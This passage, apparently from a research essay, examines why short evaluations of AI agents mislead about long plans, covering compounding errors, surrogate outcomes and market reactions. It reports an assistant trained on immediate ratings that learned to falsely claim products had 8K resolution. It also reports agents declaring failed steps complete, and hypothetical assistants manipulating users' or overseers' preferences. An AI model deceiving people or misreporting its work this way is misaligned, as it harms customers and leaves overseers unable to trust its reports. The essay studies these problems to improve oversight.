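Newer models have the same trouble with longer jobs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps, and allowed two to four hours per step. One task was to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then update it through four later versions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its tasks.

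Even so, 18.5% is far above the roughly 1% that simple multiplication gives for a typical eight-step task (0.568⁸), because failures were clustered. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some tasks were presumably easier throughout, and a failed step often left the next one without something it needed. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the steps starting from corrected code, so nobody can say how much each explanation contributes or calculate a residual.

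### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's mistakes can affect its later steps even when they don't damage what it is working on, because it reads its own record as it goes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

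To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history also hurt. Making the models larger did not remove the effect of the errors.

Models that reason at length before answering mostly avoided this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn, which would be practically impossible for a model that got only 99% of steps right. But the task, adding numbers, is unusually simple. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, and found that models with a failed attempt in the record tended to make similar mistakes in new attempts. The effect was weaker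 in the best models than in small ones, but still present. Telling a model that the earlier attempt was wrong generally did not eliminate the effect.

### When agents repair their mistakes

The product baseline can also be too low. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 80% of the time, and later finds and repairs half of its failures before they do harm. Each stage then ends up sound 90% of the time, so the agent completes the whole task 66% of the time instead of 41%, a residual of about −0.47 nats. Only repairs made after a stage ends have this effect, because the 80% pass rate already counts stages where the agent fixed its mistakes before the end.

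Agents repair many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs in which one error followed another in the same task. Agents recovered without help from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier error. Runs with complete recovery were more likely to finish the task than runs with partial or no recovery, which did about equally well. Easier tasks may account for part of that difference.

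Recovery works especially well when an agent can measure its results and return to an earlier version. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, with 2 to 12 hours per task. The agents could try a change, measure its effect and keep or discard it. Six of the models finished with at least 93% of the best score they had reached during the task. Multiplying the success rates of separate attempts would make little sense for this kind of work, because a failed attempt loses only time.

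A sandbox makes recovery easier still, because overseers can rewind it. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) restarted an agent's failed runs on a desktop computer from a well-chosen earlier point, and some then succeeded. Outside a sandbox, a company can restore old code in the same way, but it can't take back an email to its customers.

Agents also have to notice that something is wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and most recovered from commands that the game rejected. They did much worse at preparing for later stages when no error message prompted them. A subscription business has many problems that trigger no error message, such as customers quietly losing interest.

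Zeng and colleagues describe two runs in which agents made the same error but only one noticed it. Both agents were updating an old web application and upgraded a component they had not been asked to change, which altered how the application handled certain requests. One agent compared the new behavior with the original and reversed the upgrade. The other did not, and failed. The second agent's failure was typical of those in the study. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem, usually with plenty of time left.

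Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The study included only failures and used a language model to label them, so it does not show how often agents catch such mistakes in general. It does suggest that agents often fail to correct a mistake even when they have evidence against it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failure on long tasks to early mistakes that agents rarely catch, rather than to a higher rate of mistakes.

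### Failure rates over time

Dividing a plan into stages is partly arbitrary, so some researchers use time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a skilled person. The agent's chance of completing the task is then pⁿ, with n counting minutes instead of stages. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would complete 16-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

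Ord found that this simple rule fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. The rule implies that an agent's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

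In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate is constant when the curve's parameter k is 1 and falls when k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, compared with about 0.37 for people. On this view, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate would suggest, and worse on very short ones.

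The choice of curve greatly affects predictions for long plans. Here are the predictions of three curves for an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time. METR uses log-logistic curves, and the one here has a plausible slope of 1.

| Length of task, in human working time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
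| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 80 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 hours (about six months) | Practically zero | 1 in 285,000 | 1 in 126 |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are hard to tell apart at 16 hours, but at 1,000 hours they differ by a factor of more than 2,000. According to Ord, the time horizon for 99% reliability is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic, and the data do not show which curve is right.

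It is also unclear whether failure rates fall during a task. If some tasks are easy and others are hard, each with a constant failure rate, success on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The average failure rate will then appear to fall with task length even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot rule out this possibility, or even failure rates that rise during a task.

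Zhao looked for better evidence by comparing how often an agent succeeds at a task once with how often it succeeds twice in repeated runs. If agents always solve some tasks and never solve others, their successes will be concentrated in the same tasks, which suggests differences between tasks. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer data set, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that separate runs are unrelated. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

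### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an overseer runs 300 episodes to check for a rare but serious failure, such as charging customers twice, and sees none. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 episodes is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when f is about 1%, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

A 1% failure rate may be good enough for a single stage, but a plan with 100 such stages would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one failure. The true failure rate, and therefore this chance, may be much lower, but 300 episodes without a failure are too few to show that.

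To be 95% confident that a 100-stage plan has at most a 5% chance of such a failure, the overseer would need about 5,840 clean episodes in a row. At half an hour each, they would take one machine about four months, or 40 machines about three days.

However, the calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses 20% of them, as in the invented example, 300 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1.2%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 stages would rise to about 71%. The calculation also assumes that the episodes resemble the stages of the real plan. If every episode starts from a fresh copy of the billing system, even 5,840 episodes would not reveal a double charge that happens only to customers who have been through three price changes.

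## Consequences that arrive after the grading

Even when a grader judges an episode correctly, the overseer has to use a stand-in, such as this week's sign-ups, for results that will arrive months later. Much of the theory about when to trust a stand-in comes from medical research.

### When an early result can replace a late one

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a stand-in. Once we know the early result, knowing which treatment somebody received must tell us nothing more about the late result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write the criterion like this:

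W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment, S is the early result, Y is the late result, and X is what we knew about the person beforehand. ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". In the software business, W might be the choice between an old agent and a new one, S whether a project passes review, and Y whether the project is healthy a year later. Under the criterion, passing projects from the new agent must be healthy a year later as often as passing projects from the old one, and the same must hold for failing projects.

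An early result can correlate strongly with a late one and still be a poor guide to how a treatment will change it, because the treatment may affect the late result by a route that bypasses the early one. For example, smaller school classes might raise pupils' later earnings partly by improving skills that test scores don't capture. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden common cause of both results can also make the early one misleading, even if the treatment's whole effect passes through it. Suppose wealthy customers are quicker to sign up and also stay longer. Past data will then exaggerate how much a sign-up is worth, and a discount that attracts less wealthy customers will look better than it is. In the worst case, a treatment improves the early result and makes the late one worse, which statisticians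 call the surrogate paradox.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that could suppress the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and monitored their hearts. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo.

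After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving patients both drugs. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final counts as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a second trial, of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early, partly because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it.

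Every patient in the main comparison had passed the early test, so monitoring their heartbeats more carefully beforehand would not have revealed the danger. It was found by comparing them with patients given a placebo. Heart-attack survivors often die, and a doctor who saw 7.7% of them die within ten months might not have suspected the drugs. New businesses often fail too, and a company that hands all its projects to a new agent at once will have nothing similar to compare them with, so it may blame the failures on a hard market.

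### Predicting the late result from past data

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a way to use several early results together. They start with past data that include both early and late results, and fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones. This prediction is the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = average late result among past cases with early results s and background x

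They then apply the formula to a new experiment in which only the early results are available. The estimated long-run effect is the average index for people who received the treatment minus the average for those who did not.

The method needs three assumptions. First, treatment in the new experiment must be assigned at random, or at least be unrelated to anything else that affects the results once people's backgrounds are accounted for. Second, the early results must satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, early results must predict late ones in the same way in the new experiment as in the past data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that the data used for the prediction cannot test these assumptions, because no one in either data set has both a known treatment and a known late result. Testing them requires waiting for late results from people whose treatment is known.

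An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a company finds that 80% of projects that pass review are healthy a year later, compared with 40% of those that fail. Its old agent's projects pass 60% of the time. A new agent's projects pass 90% of the time, so the index predicts a large improvement. But the new agent's passing projects turn out healthy only 65% of the time:

| | Old agent | New agent, predicted | New agent, actual |
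|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that pass review | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Passing projects healthy after a year | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Failing projects healthy after a year | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All projects healthy after a year | 64% | 76% | 62.5% |

The company expects a gain of 12 percentage points but gets a loss of 1.5, even though its grading and arithmetic are correct. Prentice's criterion fails because, among projects that pass, the later outcome still depends on which agent did the work.

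The new agent would match the old one if two-thirds of its passing projects were healthy. An agent that had improved only at passing review would reach the same share. Out of every 100 projects, 60 would pass as before, and 48 of these would be healthy. Another 30 that used to fail would now pass, but only 12 of them would be healthy, the same 40% as before. So 60 of the 90 passing projects, or two-thirds, would be healthy, and the share of healthy projects among all 100 would stay at 64%. Only 65% of the new agent's passing projects are healthy, so it is doing slightly worse than an agent that had improved only at passing review.

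The company would need to follow about 60 passing projects for a year to have a good chance of detecting the drop from 80% to 65%, and by then it might well have replaced the agent.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the program and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had followed both groups for nine years. The program raised the share of people employed in an average quarter over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues built their index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, then tried to recover the 6.4-point effect using only Riverside's early results.

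They compared the index with a naive estimate, which simply assumes that the average effect so far will continue:

| Quarters of early results | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate was far too high for years because the program's benefit was large at first and then faded. The index came close to the nine-year result with six quarters of data but missed most of the effect with only one. Someone using the method in 1990 could not have known that six quarters would be enough, because only the later results showed that.

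Athey and colleagues could also use the full nine years of data to check their assumptions. Prentice's criterion looked reasonable with six quarters of early results, but comparability failed. People in Riverside were later employed at a rate about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early results. The index may still have worked because an error like this cancels out when we subtract one group's result from the other's, if it affects the program and comparison groups equally.

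The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If we drop Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters of data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. If we keep the criterion but drop comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Either way, we can't tell whether the program helped or hurt.

Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of early results that have predicted late ones in several studies. A similar library for AI agents would need records of many long plans that agents had carried out to the end. It would also go out of date quickly if each new model changed the relationship between passing review and lasting success.

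### What online platforms have learned

Large websites have much more experience of this problem, because some run more than 10,000 experiments a year and can't let each one run for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared what they had learned.

Their experience is fairly encouraging. Most of them thought that a change which helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run, and that published work exaggerates such reversals because they are interesting. In a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, the decision the company would have made after two weeks matched the one it would have made after two months 95% of the time. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a surrogate index over a longer period. After the first month, the index's estimates were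 indistinguishable from those based on actual customer revenue over 18 months.

The size of an effect is less dependable than its direction. When Pinterest began using notification badges, its daily users rose 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a policy designed to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

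Experts at the workshop also identified changes that are more prone to reversals, including changes to prices, content quality, and how aggressively a game charges its players. Facebook once removed several quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. An agent running a subscription business would constantly make decisions about price and quality. The experts also warned that the simplest stand-in, the early value of the same measure, can work poorly for a new product, and the agent's whole business would be new.

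Stand-ins also stop predicting long-term outcomes when somebody starts trying to raise them directly. One participant described a platform where people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. If a team sends every user a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise without making anyone more likely to stay. Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought something afterward, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring visitors' time on the site as well as their clicks would help, since the clickbait would probably do badly on that measure.

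Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can substitute for a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are very valuable for checking a stand-in. But the long experiments platforms have already run may be a biased sample, because teams usually stop obviously bad changes early. Platforms also have advantages over an agent's overseers, since they mostly test one change at a time to an established product and can assign it to users at random.

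### Ratings before and after the consequences

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people usually give those ratings before acting on the answers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with hindsight feedback, in which raters first see the real or simulated consequences. Models acted as shopping assistants. A customer might want an 8K television and have three to choose from, but only the assistant could see the full specifications. The researchers scored the result for the customer: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the score higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

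A larger language model played the customers during training. When it rated the assistant immediately, the ratings rose as training went on, but the score for what customers got fell below zero. The assistant had learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. When the simulated customers rated the assistant after finding out what they had bought, both the ratings and that score rose.

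Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants:

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for what the customer got (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

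People's immediate ratings did not show that one assistant was much worse. Their ratings of that assistant did not correlate significantly with how well they had done, whereas their ratings of the other assistant did. We would expect this if training a model to earn a particular rating makes that rating less informative.

The consequences were much simpler than those of a business plan, because a television either had the required feature or did not. The assistants were also small models, far weaker than today's best. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in processes with many stages.

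They also argue that the simulation can be useful without being accurate. The model that predicts the consequences isn't given the assistant's sales pitch, so the assistant gains nothing by making the pitch more misleading. But a plan could still do well because it happens to suit the simulation's mistakes. For example, if simulated customers never cancel after a price rise, training will favor agents that raise prices.

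Waiting for real consequences would remove that problem, but in the meantime an agent can influence what its raters want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her health worries and then supporting her fast-food habit. Alice ends up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Similarly, an agent running a business could earn better ratings in month six by gradually lowering its overseers' expectations.

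Liang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by scoring purchases against requirements they had fixed in advance. Overseers could also fix their targets for the business in advance, but they might then hold the agent to a target they had good reason to change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either encouraged unwanted influence in some cases or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

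### Mistakes that surface many steps later

Consequences can arrive late even within a single task. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents on long jobs involving several desktop applications. For each run, it looked for the root cause, defined as the earliest mistake that the agent did not undo and that made the task impossible to complete. It also recorded the first step at which the error became explicit. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the salad chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 and carried on. The error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished.

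The error became explicit before the end of the recording in 602 of the runs, after a median delay of 17 steps. In 361 of these runs (60%), the first clear evidence came at the last step, so an overseer who had stopped the agent one step earlier would have seen no clear sign of trouble. Most root causes were mistakes in planning or perception, such as using records from the wrong year, and work based on such mistakes can look ordinary for a long time.

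Hu and colleagues could trace the errors because they knew the correct value at every step of every task, which nobody knows for a business plan. The delays depend partly on how they built the tasks. They joined smaller tasks so that a mistake in one could spread to the next, and kept only combinations in which later checks or the final results revealed at least half of the test errors they inserted. The median delay of 17 steps is therefore not a good estimate for office work in general.

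The researchers also tested whether agents could rescue their own failed runs. They restarted the agents from points up to 25 steps after the root cause, without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent recognized the problem more than 44% of the time from any starting point. GPT 5.5 finished the job most often, but even from its best starting point it succeeded in at least one of three attempts only 25.5% of the time. Recognizing the problem helped only a little. On average, agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed it and 12.2% of the runs where they did not.

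Late in a run, an error may be easier to notice but harder to repair. When GPT 5.5 took over a run 25 steps after the root cause instead of 20, it recognized the problem more often (21.0% compared with 16.2%) but finished the job less often (18.9% compared with 25.5%). The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps the original mistake was no longer in view. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance, especially since fewer runs lasted long enough to test the later point. Still, the same thing could easily happen in a business. When customers leave in month six, their departure is easy to see, but the decision that drove them away may be hard to find among thousands of others.

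Training can help models recognize their own errors somewhat better. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, which raised the share of its errors that it recognized from 19.9% to 35.2%. But the model still completed fewer than 5% of the jobs it had previously failed.

### AI-written code after the merge

Software projects keep detailed records, so they are a good place to look for delayed consequences of AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. In early 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 code changes a month. By April 2026, the figure was 44.3, and AI had written about 90% of the changes.

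The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though we might expect it to rise if the extra code had been bad. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. The researchers treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

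Two weeks is a short time for a fault to appear. The share of changes written by AI also rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. The share of changes that developers reverse can also stay flat while the number grows. Developers each reversed about 1.4 times as many changes as before and submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

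The company also changed how it reviewed code. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Somebody has to notice a fault before the change that caused it can be reversed, so the lack of extra reversals is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

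Other projects may be moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found that human review became less common as signs of automation increased. The typical gap in human review between AI-assisted changes and others was 8.1 percentage points, though it disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. If "passed review" used to mean that a colleague had read the code and now often means that a program has, the old and new records lack what Athey and colleagues call comparability, and a company can't safely use the old ones to predict how long newly approved code will last.

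Research on longer-run maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues review earlier studies in which AI tools added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and in which developers rewrote agent-written code more often than other code. But in a controlled experiment, developers had no more trouble extending code that other people had written with AI help than code written without it. These findings may not conflict, because a person who writes code with an AI assistant can reject bad suggestions as they go, while a developer who merges an agent's finished work may never read it closely. The agent in the software business would work mostly alone, so the studies of agent-written code are probably the better guide.

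### Small decisions and slow feedback

Overseers might accept that some errors will appear late and plan to retrain the agent when they do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a "low-stakes" setting in which this would work. In that setting, no small number of decisions matters much, only average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. The model may do badly for a while when something unfamiliar happens, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Developers then don't have to foresee every difficult situation, though they still need good feedback to train on.

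Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with a model that always does what its developers want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on what happened, and T is the total number of decisions. Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of ρk/√T, which shrinks as the model makes more decisions. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for some simple learning problems. They can't prove them for neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold there.

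A delay of months greatly increases k, the number of decisions the agent makes before anyone corrects it. Suppose the agent sends 20 discount offers a day, and a bad offer costs the business at most $10. If the results arrive the next day, the agent can lose about $200 before it is corrected. If a bad offer shows up only when customers fail to renew six months later, the agent will have sent about 3,600 offers and could have lost $36,000. The most that one offer can lose is still $10, but the setting may no longer be low-stakes for a small company.

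The delay also makes the long-run guarantee much weaker. Because k has grown 180-fold, the agent must make 180², or 32,400, times as many decisions to bring the limit on its average loss back to the same level. A guarantee that took one week to reach with next-day results would take more than 600 years. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a real agent might learn much faster, but the guarantee is too weak to offer useful reassurance about a six-month plan.

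Overseers could keep k small by rating each offer when the agent makes it, based on what they expect to happen. Christiano accepts that some judgment of this kind is necessary, because the real results of a decision may take years to arrive. But the agent then learns from the overseers' predictions, which brings back every problem with stand-ins.

Some decisions are high-stakes even with fast feedback. The choice of product happens once and affects everything after it. Retraining the agent will not bring back customers who have stopped trusting the company. Christiano also points out that many small changes can do great harm if people can't understand what they are leading to.

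A company can still make its plan easier to correct. If it sells monthly subscriptions instead of annual ones, unhappy customers can leave after a few weeks, and overseers will learn about the problem sooner. It can also limit what the agent may do before the results arrive. If the agent may send only two discount offers a day for the first six months, the most the company can lose on them in that time falls from $36,000 to $3,600. The company would learn from fewer customers, but it could withhold offers from a random selection of the others and compare the two groups at renewal.

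## How other actors respond to a plan

Short tests often end before other people have had time to react to a plan, and their reactions can undo a good result. For example, comparing customers who received a discount with customers who did not would show how people respond to an occasional offer, but not what they will do once they expect one every month, or what a rival will do when it notices.

### When people learn the rule

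The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists at the time advised governments using models fitted to past data, in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on what people expected. A firm used to stable prices may mistake a general price rise for stronger demand for its own goods and hire more workers. If the government pushes prices up every year, firms and workers will come to expect it, and the extra jobs will disappear.

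We can write a simple forecasting model as:

y = F(x, θ)

Here x is what the government does, y is the result, and θ describes how people behave, as estimated from past data. The Lucas critique is that θ depends on λ, the rule the government follows when it chooses x, so the model should be y = F(x, θ(λ)). The old estimate of θ may still predict the effect of one more ordinary decision, but it can fail when the government adopts a new rule, because people learn the rule and change their behavior.

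The same thing can happen to a software company. Suppose 1,000 people visit its website each week, and 50 of them buy a $20 subscription. In a one-week trial, the agent offers $5 off and 80 people buy. The agent then plans to hold a sale every fourth week. The table shows what the company might earn in first payments over four weeks, using invented figures:

| | Three normal weeks | Fourth week | Total |
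|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Sale every fourth week, as the trial predicts | $3,000 | $1,200 | $4,200 |
| 20 buyers in each normal week learn to wait for the sale | $1,800 | $2,100 | $3,900 |
| A rival also holds a sale that week and wins the 30 extra buyers | $1,800 | $1,650 | $3,450 |

The trial correctly measured the effect of a surprise discount, but a regular discount is a different policy. The plan itself breaks what Athey and colleagues, in their work on stand-ins, call comparability. Replaying last year's sales records would not reveal the problem either, because last year's customers had no regular sale to wait for.

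A school program in Kenya shows how a good trial result can disappear when a government adopts the idea. An earlier trial in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when a charity paid for extra teachers on short contracts. The government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Tessa Bold and colleagues describe a randomized trial they set up within that program. Some schools received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, some through the government, and others received none.

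The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's teachers, on the same contract terms, had no measurable effect. Differences between the two groups of teachers explained little of the gap. The national teachers' union had fought the program, and the government eventually agreed to give the contract teachers permanent jobs. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about contract renewal.

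The union's opposition explains only part of the result, because the government also ran its program with more delays than the charity did. But the union had little reason to object to a charity's small trial, whereas a plan to hire 18,000 teachers threatened its members' terms of employment. Rivals may respond to a new subscription business in a similar way. They can ignore it while it has 50 customers and may cut their prices when it has 5,000.

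### A simulated market that reacts

Researchers can test for such reactions by simulating them. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is its cash at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has 34 software tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, paying for research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a company database with 19 tables.

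The simulated customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a hidden maximum price and a hidden minimum quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and cancel when no plan meets their standard anymore. The agent has to infer these standards from cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. Customers' tastes also drift, and the economy goes through booms and slumps.

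A simulated competitor also reacts to the agent. It occasionally improves its own product, which raises the quality that customers expect from everyone. Some of these improvements follow a preset random pattern, but if the agent has made large general improvements, the competitor copies between 20% and 50% of whatever it has not yet matched. If it copied an average of 35% each time, about 12% of the agent's original advantage would be left after five rounds (0.65⁵). The agent would keep its full advantage in a simulation where customers' expectations never changed. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder for the competitor to copy.

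Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. They ranked the models by their best runs:

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based policy | $15.8 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
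| The other 12 models | $0 to $75,000 | 21 of 36 |

Only three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and none beat a policy that involved no AI. That policy kept its prices fixed, sold to one group of customers and spent a set amount on development and advertising. But the policy had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying 24 combinations under the same random seed that the models faced and reporting the best one. The policy also had the best advertising channel for its customers built in, while the models had to discover it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

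Checking the cash balance early can also mislead. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had only about $626,000 left on day 30 because it had spent heavily on finding customers and improving the product. An overseer who stopped it then would have ended the most successful run in the study. In another run, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but finished with $33,000.

Even the final score leaves out a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol ended its best run with $11.3 million but had let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. This made sense for an agent that was told the world would end on day 500, but the owner of a real company might have preferred to keep some customers, even if that meant having less cash.

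Chen and colleagues tested how much the competitor mattered by weakening it in steps and then removing it, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The task generally became easier as the competitor weakened, and much easier once it was gone. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can look better than it is when no other actor in the test reacts to it, although the evidence comes from one model in one simulation.

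In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days. None of the models they tested finished with more than the starting $1 million, though three had done so over 500 days. The researchers conclude that most models also struggle to coordinate their decisions toward a short-term goal. Another possibility is that 50 days is too short for most investments to pay off, since costs arrive immediately and much of the revenue comes later. The agents also knew about the shorter deadline, so they were pursuing a different goal and had reason to choose different strategies. We therefore can't use these results to judge how well the first 50 days of a long run predict its end.

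The simulated competitor is much simpler than a real one. It can raise customers' expectations, but it does not start a price war or complain to a regulator. The simulation also reduces the product to a single quality score and leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

Chen and colleagues used explicit rules for most of their simulated market because they saw a weakness in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business. Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. An agent might win a large discount by promising enormous future orders, where a real wholesaler would probably ask for a deposit.

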